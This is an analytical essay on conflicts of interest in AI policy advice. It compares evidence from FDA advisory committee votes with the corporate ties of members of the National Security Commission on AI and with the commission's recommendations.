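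The exemption for officials is the government's best defence. Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor hold full-time posts, as do the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries, who are also members. But *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists David Sacks, who left his White House post in March and now co-chairs PCAST. A temporary adviser is not a full-time employee and probably not a permanent part-time one. If Sacks is a temporary adviser and has a vote on the task force, its members are not all officials and the exemption does not apply. If he only attends and offers opinions, the Cheney ruling protects the task force.

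The six companies' attendance at meetings doesn't change the answer, because nothing in the accord gives them a vote on the task force's report. It would also be hard to win a case arguing that the companies and the officials together form a second advisory committee. In December the companies mostly made promises about their own conduct, which looks more like a negotiation than collective advice to the president.

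Clayton may have another defence, because FACA lets the director of national intelligence exempt his office's advisory committees if he decides that national security prevents them from complying. The task force answers to the White House, so a court might not accept that it belongs to his office.

PCAST's risk report should be easier for outsiders to follow, because FACA requires the council to deliberate on its reports in public unless it has grounds to close a session. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang sit on PCAST, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that both attended the White House meeting on the accord. The public can therefore expect minutes of the advice they give as council members, but not of what they tell the task force as heads of Meta and Nvidia.

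## How far financial ties change advice

The minutes of an AI council might record that a member with shares in a chip maker argued for spending more on chips, but not whether she would have argued the same without the shares. To find that out, a researcher needs to compare clear answers to the same questions from many advisers with and without financial ties, and no AI commission has produced data like that.

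The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists, usually with 11 to 13 members, whether it should approve a particular drug. The members vote in public, and an official reads out their declared financial ties at the start of the meeting. Researchers can therefore compare the votes of members who have ties to the drug's sponsor, the company that wants to sell it, with the votes of colleagues without such ties who heard the same evidence.

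### Votes on one drug at a time

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined the records of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser declared a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings, but advisers recused themselves in only about 1% of attendances. The voting analysis used one yes-or-no question about a specific drug from each of 76 meetings.

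Members with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. If a colleague without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member with a tie would have a 55% chance. The paper describes this as a 10% greater chance that the meeting as a whole would favour the drug, which is a much bigger claim than the data support.

The effect came from ties to the sponsor's competitors. Members with those ties were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, although approval would presumably hurt the company that paid them. To check this result, the researchers simulated the votes 100,000 times, giving these members the same chance of voting yes as their colleagues at each meeting. The simulations produced an average of 29.5 yes votes, compared with the 36 these members actually cast.

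For ties to the sponsor itself, the estimate was in the opposite direction, but it was based on only 11 meetings and was too imprecise to mean much. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the worst sponsor conflicts, or that a tie to any drug company is a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

The researchers also recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts. Excluding them would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed the outcome of any meeting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the agency's supporters took this as proof that its conflict-of-interest policies were working, even though leading FDA critics had conducted the study.

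A meeting just outside the sample, in February 2005, went differently. A panel of 32 considered three painkillers that raised the risk of heart problems. The ten members who had been paid consultants to the drugs' makers voted 9 to 1 to keep Bextra on the market and 9 to 1 to let Vioxx return. Without them, the Columbia Journalism Review (2005) reported, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. The FDA had Bextra withdrawn within two months despite the panel's vote. This well-known case is a single meeting that reporters picked out because the result was striking.

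### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter (2014) conducted a much larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, which covered 1,379 members and 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She counted each member's answer to each question as a vote, for a total of 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions. She also looked more closely at who was paying, separating members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

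| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members without ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times | 0.48 |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 times | 0.005 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if ties made no difference. FDA advisory committee members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to favour it, while members with ties on both sides did not vote detectably differently from members with none. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, also voted more favourably. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less favourable than members without ties.

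One explanation is that an adviser who works for five rival companies has little reason to please any one of them, because she would lose little if that company stopped hiring her.

However, the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be chance, based on a rough calculation from the published p-values. Detecting an effect in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than detecting a difference between the groups. The advisory-board figure is also imprecise. The same rough calculation gives a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15, so the effect may be enormous or not much larger than that of other exclusive ties.

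Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, object that counting every question gives a meeting with 17 votes far more weight than a meeting with one. They counted one vote per member per drug, which left 5,719 votes from 1997 to 2012, and found almost no evidence that conflicts affected voting. But of the conflicts whose type they knew, 89% involved competitors and only 25% involved the sponsor, with some involving both. Their study could easily have missed an effect of ties to the sponsor alone, so the two findings are compatible.

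Golec and Cooper also tried to measure whether members voted correctly, using the FDA's final decision as one benchmark. Members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with an FDA approval. This would be more reassuring if the FDA didn't hear from the committee before deciding. The institute that published the report had lawyers from Pfizer and other large companies on its board. It seems fair to mention this in a discussion of financial ties, though it doesn't make the result wrong, any more than Public Citizen's role makes Lurie's result wrong.

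In the most recent overview, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and described the evidence on whether financial ties affect members' votes as mixed.

### How many members it takes to swing a panel of 12

An odds ratio of 1.49 is easier to picture as a vote. Suppose 12 advisers without financial ties consider a doubtful drug, and each has a 45% chance of voting yes. On average the panel will cast 5.4 yes votes, so it is more likely to reject the drug than to back it.

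A 45% chance means odds of 45 to 55, or 0.82. If someone with ties only to the sponsor replaces one of them, the odds are multiplied by 1.49 and rise to 1.22, which is a 55% chance. Each replacement therefore adds about a tenth of a vote, and it takes seven to push the average above six.

Sitting on the sponsor's advisory board has a much larger effect. It multiplies a member's odds of voting yes by 4.97, from 0.82 to 4.07, which raises the chance of a yes from 45% to 80%. Each such member adds about 0.35 of a vote, so two are enough.

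The answer depends heavily on how close the vote was to begin with:

| Chance that a member without ties votes yes | Members with ties only to the sponsor needed to change the likely majority | Members of the sponsor's advisory board needed |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 3 | 1 |
| 45% | 7 | 2 |
| 40% | Even 12 are not enough | 4 |

In Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of the people at a typical meeting had a conflict of any kind, or one or two people on a panel of 12. If each member has a 45% chance of voting yes, replacing one with someone who has an ordinary exclusive tie raises the chance of seven or more yes votes from 26% to 28%. Replacing one with someone who sits on a company's advisory board raises it to 33%. This is consistent with Lurie and colleagues' finding that ties slightly changed the vote count at many meetings but never reversed the outcome.

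The calculation assumes that members vote independently, so it leaves out any influence that members with ties have on other votes. Until 2007, FDA panel members voted one after another, so an early yes from a respected cardiologist could have influenced everyone who voted later. Members with ties can also persuade others during several hours of discussion.

### How often the FDA follows the advice

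A biased vote does the most damage when the agency follows the committee's recommendation, as the FDA usually does. Joseph Daval, a lawyer who studied the FDA's decisions, told a conference that a year after the committee voted, the agency's decisions matched the vote 86% of the time, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. The FDA declined to approve 67% of the drugs that received a negative vote, so their sponsors still had a reasonable chance of approval.

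The FDA's own scientists read the same trial data, though, and would often have reached the same answer without the committee. The agency seems more willing to depart from its committees' advice on products already on sale. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* reported that the agency did so after 13 of 27 meetings about safety actions, such as new warnings or withdrawals.

The FDA can also avoid a difficult vote by not referring a drug to an advisory committee. It referred about half of new drugs to a committee in 2010 and 6% in 2021.

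### Did the money come first, or the opinion?

None of these studies shows that money changed anyone's mind. Suppose an oncologist runs a trial in 2015 and sees several patients recover. She praises the drug so enthusiastically that the company invites her onto its advisory board in 2017, and in 2019 she votes to approve its next drug. In the data she is a member with an exclusive tie who voted for the sponsor, but she formed her favorable opinion before the company paid her, and the payments may not have affected her vote.

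Financial ties may change what people think (influence), or people may get the tie, or the seat, because of what they already think (selection). Pham-Kanter's pattern fits both. If ties influence people, payments from rival companies may cancel out. Selection could produce the same pattern if companies compete to hire the best experts, who end up working for many of them, but fill their own advisory boards with people who like their products. Selection would also explain why the effect is largest for advisory board members.

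Founders who sit on AI commissions can be selected for their optimism about AI twice. People who expect AI to do enormous good are more likely to found AI companies, and a president who shares that hope is more likely to appoint them, just as presidents tend to appoint advisers who share their party's politics. Few people who know the industry would doubt that many of these founders sincerely believe what they say about AI.

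Selecting speakers can distort advice even when every speaker is sincere. This selection is often visible at the FDA's public hearings, where Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which sponsors had flown a speaker to a meeting. A company will naturally fly in a patient whose tumour shrank, and her truthful account can give the committee a misleading idea of how patients fare. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Results for committee members have been far less consistent. At 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023, 43% of public speakers reported a conflict, according to Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*.

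The distinction matters mostly for the remedy, since selling her shares won't change what a member already believed when she was appointed.

### Separating selection from influence

A sudden rule change can help show whether financial ties affect advice, because it removes the ties without waiting for members to change their opinions. In 2007 Congress limited the FDA's use of conflict-of-interest waivers for advisory committee members. The share of meetings with at least one conflicted member had been between 70% and 90%; it fell to 29% in 2008 and 3% in 2010. If ties had made members more likely to vote for approval, approval votes should have become less common.

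Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members' average expertise dropped sharply after the law and that votes for approval became more common. They suggest that excluding people with financial ties also excluded the people best able to spot a weak application.

That is a drawback advocates of strict rules should take seriously. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The FDA stopped having members vote in turn in the same year, and the drugs that reached committees after 2007 may have been better. A stronger design would compare how voting changed in different committees. Lurie and colleagues found declared conflicts in 51% of attendances at the anaesthetics committee but only 10% at the reproductive health committee. The law should have changed voting much more in the first than in the second, whereas a general improvement in drugs should have affected both.

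*Experts and Financial Ties* (Kyle and Camara) used a statistical model to separate each member's skill from the bias that goes with financial ties. Members with ties were more likely to vote for a drug, but they were also more skilled, having published more and won more research grants. Removing the ties would change the votes only slightly. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how a skilled, unbiased member would vote, which nobody can observe directly.

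A more direct method would be to compare an adviser's votes on a company's drugs before and after the company started paying her. This would rule out lasting differences in temperament between advisers as an explanation. The comparison could still mislead if, for example, an oncologist came to favour the company's drugs a year before it first paid her.

The cleanest way to measure how appointing people with financial ties changes a panel's advice would be for the FDA to draw its panels at random from a list of qualified experts, some with ties and some without. Chance would then decide how many members with ties heard each application, so any difference between the panels' recommendations would be due to who was on them. This still would not show whether the money had formed the experts' opinions, because they would already have their ties when they joined. Testing that would require assigning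 the payments at random, which no ethics board is likely to approve.

### Why AI commissions are harder to study

AI commissions usually work toward a text that every member can accept rather than vote on one product, so there is no record of what each member wanted. A member who gets a paragraph removed in the second draft may have more effect than one who speaks at every meeting, but this would be visible only in the drafts.

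The texts are also long. The final report of NSCAI, the national security commission that Eric Schmidt chaired, ran to more than 700 pages. A researcher could mark every recommendation in such a report that would benefit a member's company, but would then need to know how many of them a commission without those members would have made. That is hard to estimate because there has been only one NSCAI, whereas the FDA studies had hundreds of meetings to compare.

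The third difficulty is that the drug findings may not fully apply to AI commissions. An FDA vote is about one company's product, and a competitor may well lose from it. AI commissions mostly give advice that affects many companies at once. If a commission recommends that the government spend $30 billion more on computing, Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and Google may all gain. An investor with stakes in all four has ties spread across rivals, like Pham-Kanter's least worrying group, but her interests add up instead of cancelling out.

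So the reassuring half of her finding probably does not apply to advice about the whole industry. It may still apply where companies' interests conflict, for example over whether a chip maker may sell to China or whether developers must open their models to outsiders. The worrying half applies more readily, because a chief executive's tie to her own company is far stronger than a few thousand dollars in consulting fees. Nobody has measured how a tie of that size affects votes, since the FDA would be very unlikely to let a sponsor's chief executive vote.

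### What insiders say about AI policy

Because there are no votes to count, researchers have asked people who watch the process. Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Only two interviewees came from government, a current and a former congressional staffer. The researchers showed all the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

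| Channel | What it means | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials think about | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct participation in policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping what researchers and think tanks tell officials | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people and companies | 7 |
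| Media capture | Shaping press coverage that officials and voters read | 7 |

A seat on a commission gives a company at least four ways to influence policy. Its executive can take part directly and help decide which questions come up. She may also be the only person present who knows what the company's tests found, and the appointment itself adds to her standing. Financial ties, the subject of nearly all the FDA research, might therefore be a fairly small part of how companies affect AI policy.

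Most interviewees worried that industry would secure weak rules or none, the opposite of the classic theory, in which large companies ask for heavy regulation to keep out small ones. But most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

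Interviews can reveal how influence might work, especially in private conversations that leave no documents, but they are a poor way to measure how much of it there is. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, nearly all of them, and media capture in seven, but that doesn't mean agenda-setting is twice as powerful. Showing people a list of mechanisms also makes them more likely to name what is on it. Wei and colleagues approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the interviews left out people who could have described the lobbying from the inside or disputed the whole account. The interviews are also nearly three years old, and American AI policy has changed a great deal since.

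### What companies bring to an open process

Public comments on proposed rules are a useful comparison because anyone can submit one. If companies' main advantage is that they know more, it should be visible in their comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* with 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for comment about AI from ten agencies. They used language models to extract every source the commenters cited.

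Businesses sent the most comments, 709, but cited relatively little. Comments from universities, advocacy groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, and the 38 who did so most included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

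This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical literature, at least in public. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses they typically represent, so the two groups may be dividing the work between them. Citation counts also miss the knowledge that makes companies valuable as advisers. For example, a developer that describes how its own model failed a test has nothing to cite, and it may prefer to describe the failure in a private meeting.

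The researchers also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. They mention an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments and then reject them, particularly comments from well-resourced groups.

Members of a commission both bring evidence and write the recommendations. An outside academic can send NSCAI or PCAST a well-sourced paper, but she will not be there when the members decide what to cut from the report.

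A government could make its next AI commission much easier to study, at little cost, by having each member answer the same 20 specific questions in writing before the first meeting and after the last. The questions might include whether developers should need a licence or whether the government should build its own data centres. The government would then publish both sets of answers with the drafts. If the executives already differed from the academics on the first day, the appointments had tilted the commission. If the academics had moved toward the executives by the last day, mainly on questions that affected the executives' companies, that would be some evidence of the executives' influence, though the executives might simply have had the better arguments.

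## The National Security Commission on AI: its members' interests and its recommendations

NSCAI did not publish its members' views from before they started work, so nobody can measure how much the executives on the commission influenced the other members. But a fair amount of information about the members' business interests is public, and the final report is detailed enough to show who would have profited from each proposal.

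Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. AIP named Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind it. The commission started with $10 million and 22 months to do its work. C4ISRNET doubted that this would be enough in *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019).

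The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees picked one commissioner apiece. The Defense Department picked two and the Commerce Department one. Inside Defense used congressional records to work out who had chosen whom:

| Commissioner | Chosen by | Position at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Mac Thornberry, Republican | Technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company |
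| Robert Work (vice-chair) | Jack Reed, Democrat | Former deputy defense secretary, at a think tank |
| Safra Catz | Devin Nunes, Republican | Chief executive, Oracle |
| Steve Chien | Adam Schiff, Democrat | AI researcher, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Mignon Clyburn | Frank Pallone, Democrat | Former telecoms regulator |
| Chris Darby | Mark Warner, Democrat | Head of In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed venture fund |
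| Kenneth Ford | Bill Nelson, Democrat | Head of a research institute in Florida |
| José-Marie Griffiths | John Thune, Republican | President, Dakota State University |
| Eric Horvitz | Adam Smith, Democrat | Director, Microsoft Research Labs |
| Andy Jassy | Greg Walden, Republican | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services |
| Gilman Louie | Commerce Department | Venture capitalist |
| William Mark | Defense Department | Head of computing research, SRI International |
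| Jason Matheny | Richard Burr, Republican | Former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm |
| Katharina McFarland | Jim Inhofe, Republican | Former Pentagon head of acquisition |
| Andrew Moore | Defense Department | Head of AI, Google Cloud |

Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore worked for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, respectively. Schmidt still advised Alphabet and owned a large stake in it, and Louie sat on technical advisory boards at Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon chose Moore while he was a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, though he had already agreed to join Google.

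Fourteen people and departments filled the commission's fifteen seats, so nobody was responsible for its overall balance. Each could defend choosing someone who runs a large cloud business, since that experience was obviously useful to a commission on AI and defence, but nobody had to decide whether it needed several such people. The only candidate known to have dropped out on ethics advice was a politician, Senator Martin Heinrich. Senator Warner had first picked him, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that he could not serve.

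### What the four companies had at stake

The largest contract at stake at the time was JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years. When Catz and Jassy joined the commission, their companies were in court over it because Oracle had sued to stop a tender that it thought favoured Amazon. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and Amazon then sued.

Amazon also had the CIA's cloud contract, won in 2013 and worth about $600 million. Microsoft was developing headsets for the army. Google had withdrawn from the JEDI bidding in 2018 and let a Pentagon image-recognition contract lapse after its employees protested, but its cloud business, where Moore worked, was still seeking government customers. Oracle sold databases throughout the government and was trying to catch up in cloud computing. In November 2020, while the commission was finishing its report, the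 CIA divided its next big cloud contract among Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM.

This rivalry limited what a commissioner could do for one firm. Jassy could hardly have added a sentence favouring Amazon unnoticed, because Catz and Horvitz were also reading the draft. But all four companies shared an interest in any proposal for the government to buy more computing power or more commercial AI.

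### Eric Schmidt's investments

Schmidt's position was different because he invested in new companies throughout his time as chair. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he had put money into an AI start-up within months of his appointment. CNBC counted more than 50 investments in AI companies during his tenure, by Schmidt or by funds and other entities connected to him. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) drew on this report and another by the technology site Protocol in a letter to the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin.

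Schmidt personally invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight. He disclosed the investment to the government, but the public didn't learn of its connection to his advisory work until CNBC reported it. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while he chaired the commission. The firm had also backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected to receive up to $950 million for work on a battlefield data system.

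The $950 million was a ceiling, and the Air Force gave dozens of companies the same right to compete for orders under it. Warren also cited more than $2 billion invested in AI companies by Schmidt and his business partners together. In the letter, she does not connect any contract to a particular recommendation by the commission.

Winters lists more of Schmidt's holdings, including a 20% stake in the hedge fund D.E. Shaw and an investment in the start-up Abacus.AI. The list also includes the quantum technology company SandboxAQ, which separated from Alphabet only in 2022, after the commission had closed. Schmidt's exact holdings at the time are hard to establish because the commission withheld his 38-page disclosure form. EPIC (2021) noted that such forms usually take a dozen pages at most.

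Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that the investments were a conflict of interest, though technically legal. Schmidt's spokesman replied that he had followed all the rules.

### The trip to Beijing

*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, a 2024 investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, examines Schmidt's links to China. The group began as a project devoted to Google, and Oracle has acknowledged helping to fund it. Tax filings showed that in 2019 a non-profit fund controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. Hillhouse invested in many Chinese AI companies, including Yitu, whose facial recognition software Chinese police use.

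The group also obtained emails about a trip Schmidt made to China in November 2019, two weeks after the commission had warned in its interim report about competition with China. In September, an employee of Schmidt Futures, his private philanthropic venture, asked the commission's research director whom Schmidt might meet about AI "in a personal capacity." The director agreed to help, and the employee then assigned tasks, including writing a page on interesting companies in Beijing.

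These emails do not show any contact with a Chinese AI company or which names the commission's staff suggested. Press reports and other public records show that Schmidt met two investors in Chinese AI firms, Kai-Fu Lee of Sinovation Ventures and Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister. According to a Chinese university's summary, he told Fu that the US should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. Schmidt's think tank declined to comment, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

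The Tech Transparency Project presents this as a contradiction between Schmidt's warnings and his investments. There may well be a contradiction, but that is weak evidence that he skewed the commission's advice to enrich himself. The commission recommended tighter export controls and closer screening of Chinese investment, which would tend to hurt the companies Hillhouse owned. Its final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" that the West had to compete with.

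### What the law did and did not forbid

The courts ruled against the commission over its closed meetings and records, but no court or agency is known to have found that Schmidt broke an ethics law. The chair of an advisory commission can legally buy shares in a start-up and does not have to tell the public, since most advisers file confidential forms. The Beacon investment was therefore lawful but undisclosed, as were the fund's stake in Hillhouse and, on the evidence so far, the stakes in defence contractors.

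To breach section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, Schmidt would have had to work without a waiver on a particular matter that directly affected one of his investments. A proposal to double AI research spending is almost certainly too broad to count as a particular matter, because it affects universities and companies nationwide. A proposal to give more Pentagon contracts to young technology companies comes closer, because it benefits a narrower group of companies, including some he had invested in. Warren, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Austin 21 months after the final report whether Schmidt or anyone else on the commission had received a waiver, and whether officials had ever told a member to recuse themselves or sell anything. Her having to ask suggests that little of this information was public.

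There was some doubt about whether Section 208, which applies to the executive branch, covered the commissioners. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) objected that a body with twelve members chosen by Congress could not constitutionally sit in the executive branch, and said that his administration would treat it as separate. But the statute probably did apply, because Congress had placed the commission in the executive branch in the text of the law, a federal judge relied on that text in the records case, and Schmidt served as a special government employee.

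The claim about staff time remains an allegation because the names of the people who received the tasks are blacked out in the released emails. Special government employees may not ask subordinates to do private work in office hours, and helping with a personal trip could break that rule. If the recipients worked for the government, Schmidt's office had a serious problem, but there may have been nothing improper beyond the original request if they worked for Schmidt Futures. The most serious allegation, that he steered the commission's advice toward his own investments, has to be tested against what the commission recommended.

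### Who gains from the recommendations

The commission submitted its final report on 1 March 2021. The report has 16 chapters and includes draft legislation for Congress. The table sorts 13 of the report's proposals by their likely effect on the companies that commissioners worked for or invested in.

| Likely effect | Proposal | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Brings revenue | Agencies look first to commercial AI products | Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all sell them |
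| Brings revenue | Defence AI research rises to $8 billion a year by 2025 | Defence suppliers, including start-ups Schmidt had backed |
| Brings revenue | Civilian AI research doubles yearly to $32 billion by 2026 | Mostly universities and laboratories, which would rent more computing power |
| Brings revenue | A shared research cloud, at $30 million a year | Cloud companies, as suppliers |
| Brings revenue | Four times as many Pentagon contracts with young technology firms | Start-ups and their investors; large suppliers face more competition |
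| Costs them or helps rivals | An open knowledge network, at $25 million a year | Smaller competitors of Google |
| Costs them or helps rivals | Large awards for top researchers at universities and research institutions | Companies trying to hire the same people lose |
| Costs them or helps rivals | More technical staff in government | Agencies could build more and buy less |
| Costs them or helps rivals | Chinese investors must disclose stakes in sensitive technology | Start-ups may lose a source of money |
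| No clear effect | Tax credit for making chips in the US | Chip manufacturers |
| No clear effect | Export controls on chip-making equipment | Equipment makers lose sales |
| No clear effect | More green cards and a visa for entrepreneurs | Every employer that hires engineers, including rivals |
| No clear effect | Limits on the risks of autonomous weapons, but no ban | Arms makers keep a market |

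Sorted this way, the proposals look fairly even, but their budgets differ greatly. The open knowledge network would have cost $25 million a year and the researchers' awards about $125 million at their peak, according to NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), while the two research budgets together would have reached $40 billion. A programme's budget is only a rough guide to its effect on a company, since losing a hundred of the best researchers could cost Google far more than $125 million. Still, the commission was much bolder in proposing more government spending than in proposing measures that might hurt its members' companies.

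How much of the civilian research money would have reached those companies depends on how researchers spent it. If a tenth of the $32 billion had gone on rented computing power, cloud providers would have shared $3.2 billion a year. But the commission's priorities also included work that companies may not pay for, such as testing methods, privacy and protection against attacks on AI systems. Governments have good reason to fund this research regardless of who sits on their commissions.

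The research cloud is a smaller but more revealing proposal. NSCAI wanted to give academics computing power through partnerships with private companies, "avoiding high startup costs of a government-run data center." Three commissioners worked for large cloud providers that could supply the service, and a fourth ran one. The $30 million involved was trivial for these companies, since Amazon's cloud business took in that much about every six hours in 2020. But the reasoning is weak, because renting nearly always has lower start-up costs than building. The relevant comparison is the total cost over ten years of heavy use. Renting may have been the right answer for a programme this small, and academics had been asking for something like it. A member with no ties to a cloud company would have been more likely to ask for that comparison.

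Members' interests also differed. The commission proposed quadrupling the Pentagon's contracts with young firms, which would help investors such as Schmidt and Louie but give established suppliers more competition. It also wanted program managers to include at least one non-traditional contractor whenever they sought bids. If the four large companies had controlled the text, they might have left these proposals out, although Amazon and Google probably still counted as newcomers in much of the defence market.

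### Chips, export controls, visas and weapons

The firmest restrictions in the final report fell on companies without a commissioner. The commission wanted the US, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse nearly all licences to sell China the most advanced chip-making machines. *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters report in The Financial Express, notes that suppliers of chip-making equipment include Applied Materials and Lam Research in the US, Nikon and Canon in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. By contrast, NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) advised against controls on AI algorithms, which Google and Microsoft make.

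There is a good technical reason for the difference. The machines are physical goods made by a handful of firms, whereas algorithms were widely available and a ban would probably have failed. The reasoning also suited most of the companies represented on the commission, as someone worried about capture would notice. NSCAI also wanted the Commerce Department to consult its technical advisory committees before controlling any emerging technology, so that officials would hear from industry and academia first, which would have given companies another chance to object.

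Chip subsidies are harder to link to the commissioners' interests, because the tax credit would have gone to manufacturers and none of the commissioners ran one. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that later chip legislation could directly benefit companies in Schmidt's network of investments. That is possible, but an investor with stakes in enough technology companies will own something that gains from almost any technology subsidy, so the benefit is weak evidence about why he supported this one.

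The commission's immigration proposals, which VentureBeat covered alongside the spending proposals, included more visas for skilled workers. These would have helped all four large companies recruit, but would not have brought them revenue directly. Start-ups, universities and the immigrants themselves would also have benefited. American employers have wanted similar changes for decades, as have many economists with no commercial interest in them.

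The commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons and asked the US to work with allies and rivals to reduce the risks. It also wanted a clear public statement that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Opposing the ban kept a market open for Rebellion Defense and similar companies. Google had less to gain because it had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon already opposed a ban, and three commissioners, Work, McFarland and Matheny, had held senior defence or intelligence posts. Their backgrounds explain the commission's position at least as well as anyone's investments do.

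### What the report left out

The final report does not propose breaking up large technology companies, restraining their acquisitions, or making AI developers liable for harm. The binding rules it does propose for companies concern dealings with foreigners. For example, chip sellers would have to certify that buyers will not use certain AI chips for mass surveillance, and Chinese investors would have to declare their stakes. The recommendations would have placed no new duty on a company selling an AI system to an American hospital or employer.

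In its chapter on civil liberties, the commission asked Congress to require security agencies to assess the risks of AI systems that affect Americans and to report on them. Winters's complaint that the commission made no specific recommendations to Congress to protect individuals is therefore a little unfair, though the proposed duties fell on government and only indirectly on private vendors.

The commission's mandate reasonably explains some of these gaps. Congress had told it to study AI in relation to national competitiveness, technological advantage, research, training, military risk, ethics and data standards. Liability for a faulty hiring tool is only distantly related to those topics. But the commission chose to interpret its mandate broadly on other subjects. It wrote whole chapters on patents and immigration, so it could also have covered competition policy.

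NSCAI warned that "one wrong bet by an incumbent" could endanger the country's technological lead if an industry lacked competition, and it worried about a growing divide between those with computing power and those without. It recommended regional technology clusters, contracts for start-ups and shared resources for researchers, all of which help small companies without taking anything from large ones. In October 2020, the Democratic staff of a House antitrust subcommittee had instead proposed to address the power of Google and Amazon by stopping dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them. The commission could have rejected that proposal and given its reasons, but it did not address it.

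Schmidt's own views fit the omissions. In 2020, after Representative Will Hurd argued that breaking up great American companies was no way to beat China, Schmidt made a similar argument (Vanian, 2020). He had already made a similar argument about regulation inside the commission. In an August 2019 email that EPIC (2021) obtained, he commented on a statement of the members' beliefs, writing that some of the most innovative uses of AI would appear first in China because of its lack of regulation and its "large and forgiving startup market."

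This is the best direct evidence of a member shaping how the commission saw AI, and it contains no request for money. It looks more like a shared outlook than a corrupt bargain. Schmidt had spent his career in an industry that grew quickly with few rules, and he thought AI would too. A blind trust would not have changed that view. A consumer lawyer or an antitrust economist on the commission could at least have made him argue for it, but the closest it had was Clyburn, the former telecoms regulator.

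### Would other advisers have recommended the same?

No second commission studied the same questions without technology executives, so there is no clean comparison. But several groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time. In 2019 the Computing Community Consortium, a mostly academic group, asked for a national infrastructure of shared data and computing for AI research. In June 2020 a bipartisan group of senators and representatives proposed a tax credit for chip factories much like the one the commission later endorsed. In September 2020 a task force of eight members of the House Armed Services Committee urged the US to win the AI race, with the Manhattan Project as its model.

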